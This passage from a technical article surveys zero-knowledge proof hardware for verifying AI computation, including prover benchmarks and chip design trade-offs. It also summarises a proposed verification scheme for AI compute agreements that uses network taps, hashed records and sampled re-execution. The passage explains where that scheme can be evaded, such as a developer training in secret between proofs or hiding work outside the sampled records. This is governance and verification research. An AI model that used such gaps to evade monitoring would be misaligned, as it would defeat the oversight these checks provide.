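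Memory often limits how quickly a proof can be produced. In *zkComposer*'s tests, a prover for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens, compared with 0.095 seconds to run the model. The server had 192 cores, but using more than 16 threads didn't help because the threads were waiting for data. zkComposer splits the model into parts and proves each one separately. To link two neighbouring parts, the prover commits once to the values that pass between them and uses the same commitment in both proofs. This made proving up to 6.8 times faster. Proving the parts one after another instead of in parallel cut peak memory use by a factor of up to 8.1.

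Custom chips could build such memory savings into their layout. They could also take advantage of a model's weights staying the same between requests. A prover can commit to the weights once, but it still has to prove for each request that it used the committed values. In VeriLoRA, this step took about 11.5 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Merging these steps across requests could save a lot of work, but none of the 20 designs does this.

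Existing AI chips may be a better starting point than new ones. Google's TPUs and the tensor cores in Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices of small numbers quickly, and a programmer can express field arithmetic as these matrix multiplications. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers, for example, takes 1,024 multiplications of single bytes. One project used a TPU to compute number theoretic transforms up to ten times as fast as a GPU system. Another used tensor cores to make proofs 36 times as fast as on a GPU without them.

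Developers could also choose number formats that suit both the model and the proof. A sum of 4,096 products of signed 8-bit integers never exceeds about 67 million, which fits easily into a 31-bit field. If the model ran entirely on such numbers, the chip's ordinary matrix units would produce the values the prover needs, without a second run. Small language models have produced nearly the same output with 12-bit integers, but it is unclear whether such formats are accurate enough for training.

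### When the chip's owner is the adversary

Zebra protects a chip's buyer from the factory that made it, but in AI governance the buyer may be the party under suspicion. If rival governments agree to run only approved models, or to limit the training of new ones, a developer could break the agreement with chips that work correctly. The developer also controls the building, the software and the power supply.

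Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, proposes a way to check such an agreement. The paper assumes that the owner wants to cheat without anyone noticing, and that the inspecting side wants to steal the owner's secrets. The proposed system records network traffic and re-executes samples of the work:

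1. Simple devices called network taps copy all traffic entering or leaving a group of chips. They send the inspectors only hashes of the data.
2. The owner keeps the data and a list of what each part is. It also recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the taps aren't leaking anything else.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
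4. At least three computers, trusted by the owner, the inspectors and a third party respectively, check the data against the hashes and run the computation again.
5. They test the result against the agreed rules, such as a list of approved models. A minimal verdict leaves the isolated area only if all the computers agree.

External verifiers may need fast AI chips that nobody trusts. If so, a small trusted computer gives each chip the inputs but withholds the output the owner claims. The chip can't copy that output, so it has to run the computation to produce a match.

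Re-execution must reproduce the output exactly, including the rounding. Cankaya argues this is possible if the owner records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, the batch size and how the work was divided among chips. A program can then imitate the original order of additions on different hardware. So far Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using a program that isn't yet optimised for speed.

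Sampling keeps the verifier's workload small. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. Sampling works better for finding a secret training run than for finding a weapon, because a training run takes a great many computations and catching one false record is enough to expose the owner. But at a site with 100,000 AI chips, 0.1% of the work equals the output of 100 chips.

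#### Zero-knowledge proofs as plan B

Cankaya suggests zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative for the evaluation step. The taps, hashes and random samples would stay, but the owner would prove each sampled computation instead of supplying its data to the isolated computers. Devices that the inspectors control would then not have to handle the owner's secrets during this step.

Proving only a sample of computations makes even slow proofs practical. At zkLLM's speed, 3,000 proofs of 2,048 tokens each would take one GPU about 28 days, or 28 GPUs about one day. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would take about 16 hours.

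Cankaya considers two other problems unsolved. The first is that converting a model to integers changes its outputs, so they are no longer identical to those that the taps recorded, and nobody has yet reproduced the exact floating-point rounding inside a proof. The conversion hardly affects the model's quality, though. In zkLLM's tests, a 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only from 6.520 to 6.528. The second problem is that most systems reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which a developer may want to keep secret.

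A proof also can't show that the owner did nothing else. The owner could prove one computation, then secretly train a model on the same chip an hour later, so physical monitoring would still be needed. Cankaya's system tries to account for everything that leaves the monitored chips. Inspectors would look for hidden radio or power-line signals. They could also fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for parts of it at short notice. Correct answers would show that the owner had no room to store anything else.

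### Building provers into AI chips

The main argument for a built-in prover is that nobody has to trust the chip. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Rival states are unlikely to agree on a trusted AI chip, but they could agree on a proof system and each write their own verifier. A prover on the same chip as the model could also use the model's intermediate values without moving or recomputing them. Xia and colleagues expect that chips designed for both running models and proving their computations could, in the long term, make proofs a standard feature of AI infrastructure.

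For now, the arguments against building provers into AI chips seem stronger. Within a few years, proof systems have moved from 256-bit fields to much smaller ones and adopted new kinds of commitment. Xia and colleagues warn that a chip made for one generation of proofs could be obsolete before it ships. Cankaya wants a system that works with chips already in data centres and adds less than 10% to their cost, ideally less than 1%. New AI chips take years to arrive, and existing chips would keep running without provers.

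Sampling further weakens the case for putting a prover in every AI chip. If inspectors check only a few thousand computations, a small group of ordinary GPUs can produce all the proofs later from recorded data, and most of the built-in provers would sit idle. A dedicated prover makes more sense when every output needs a proof before anyone acts on it, as with a small, fixed image classifier that controls a weapon. Such a network could use integers and simple activations from the start, as SafetyNets did.

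For large models, designers could add more modest features first. Integer formats and a fixed order of additions would make both proofs and re-execution easier. Circuits that hash intermediate values as the chip produces them would let a developer commit to its work immediately and prove selected parts later. One existing system does something similar for fine-tuning, and trusted hardware re-executes the selected parts. It slows training by 11 to 36% and stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples of a 14-billion-parameter model. Dedicated hashing circuits might reduce the slowdown, and they would remain useful if the proof system changed. The owner could still run work that it never committed to, so inspectors would also need the network taps.
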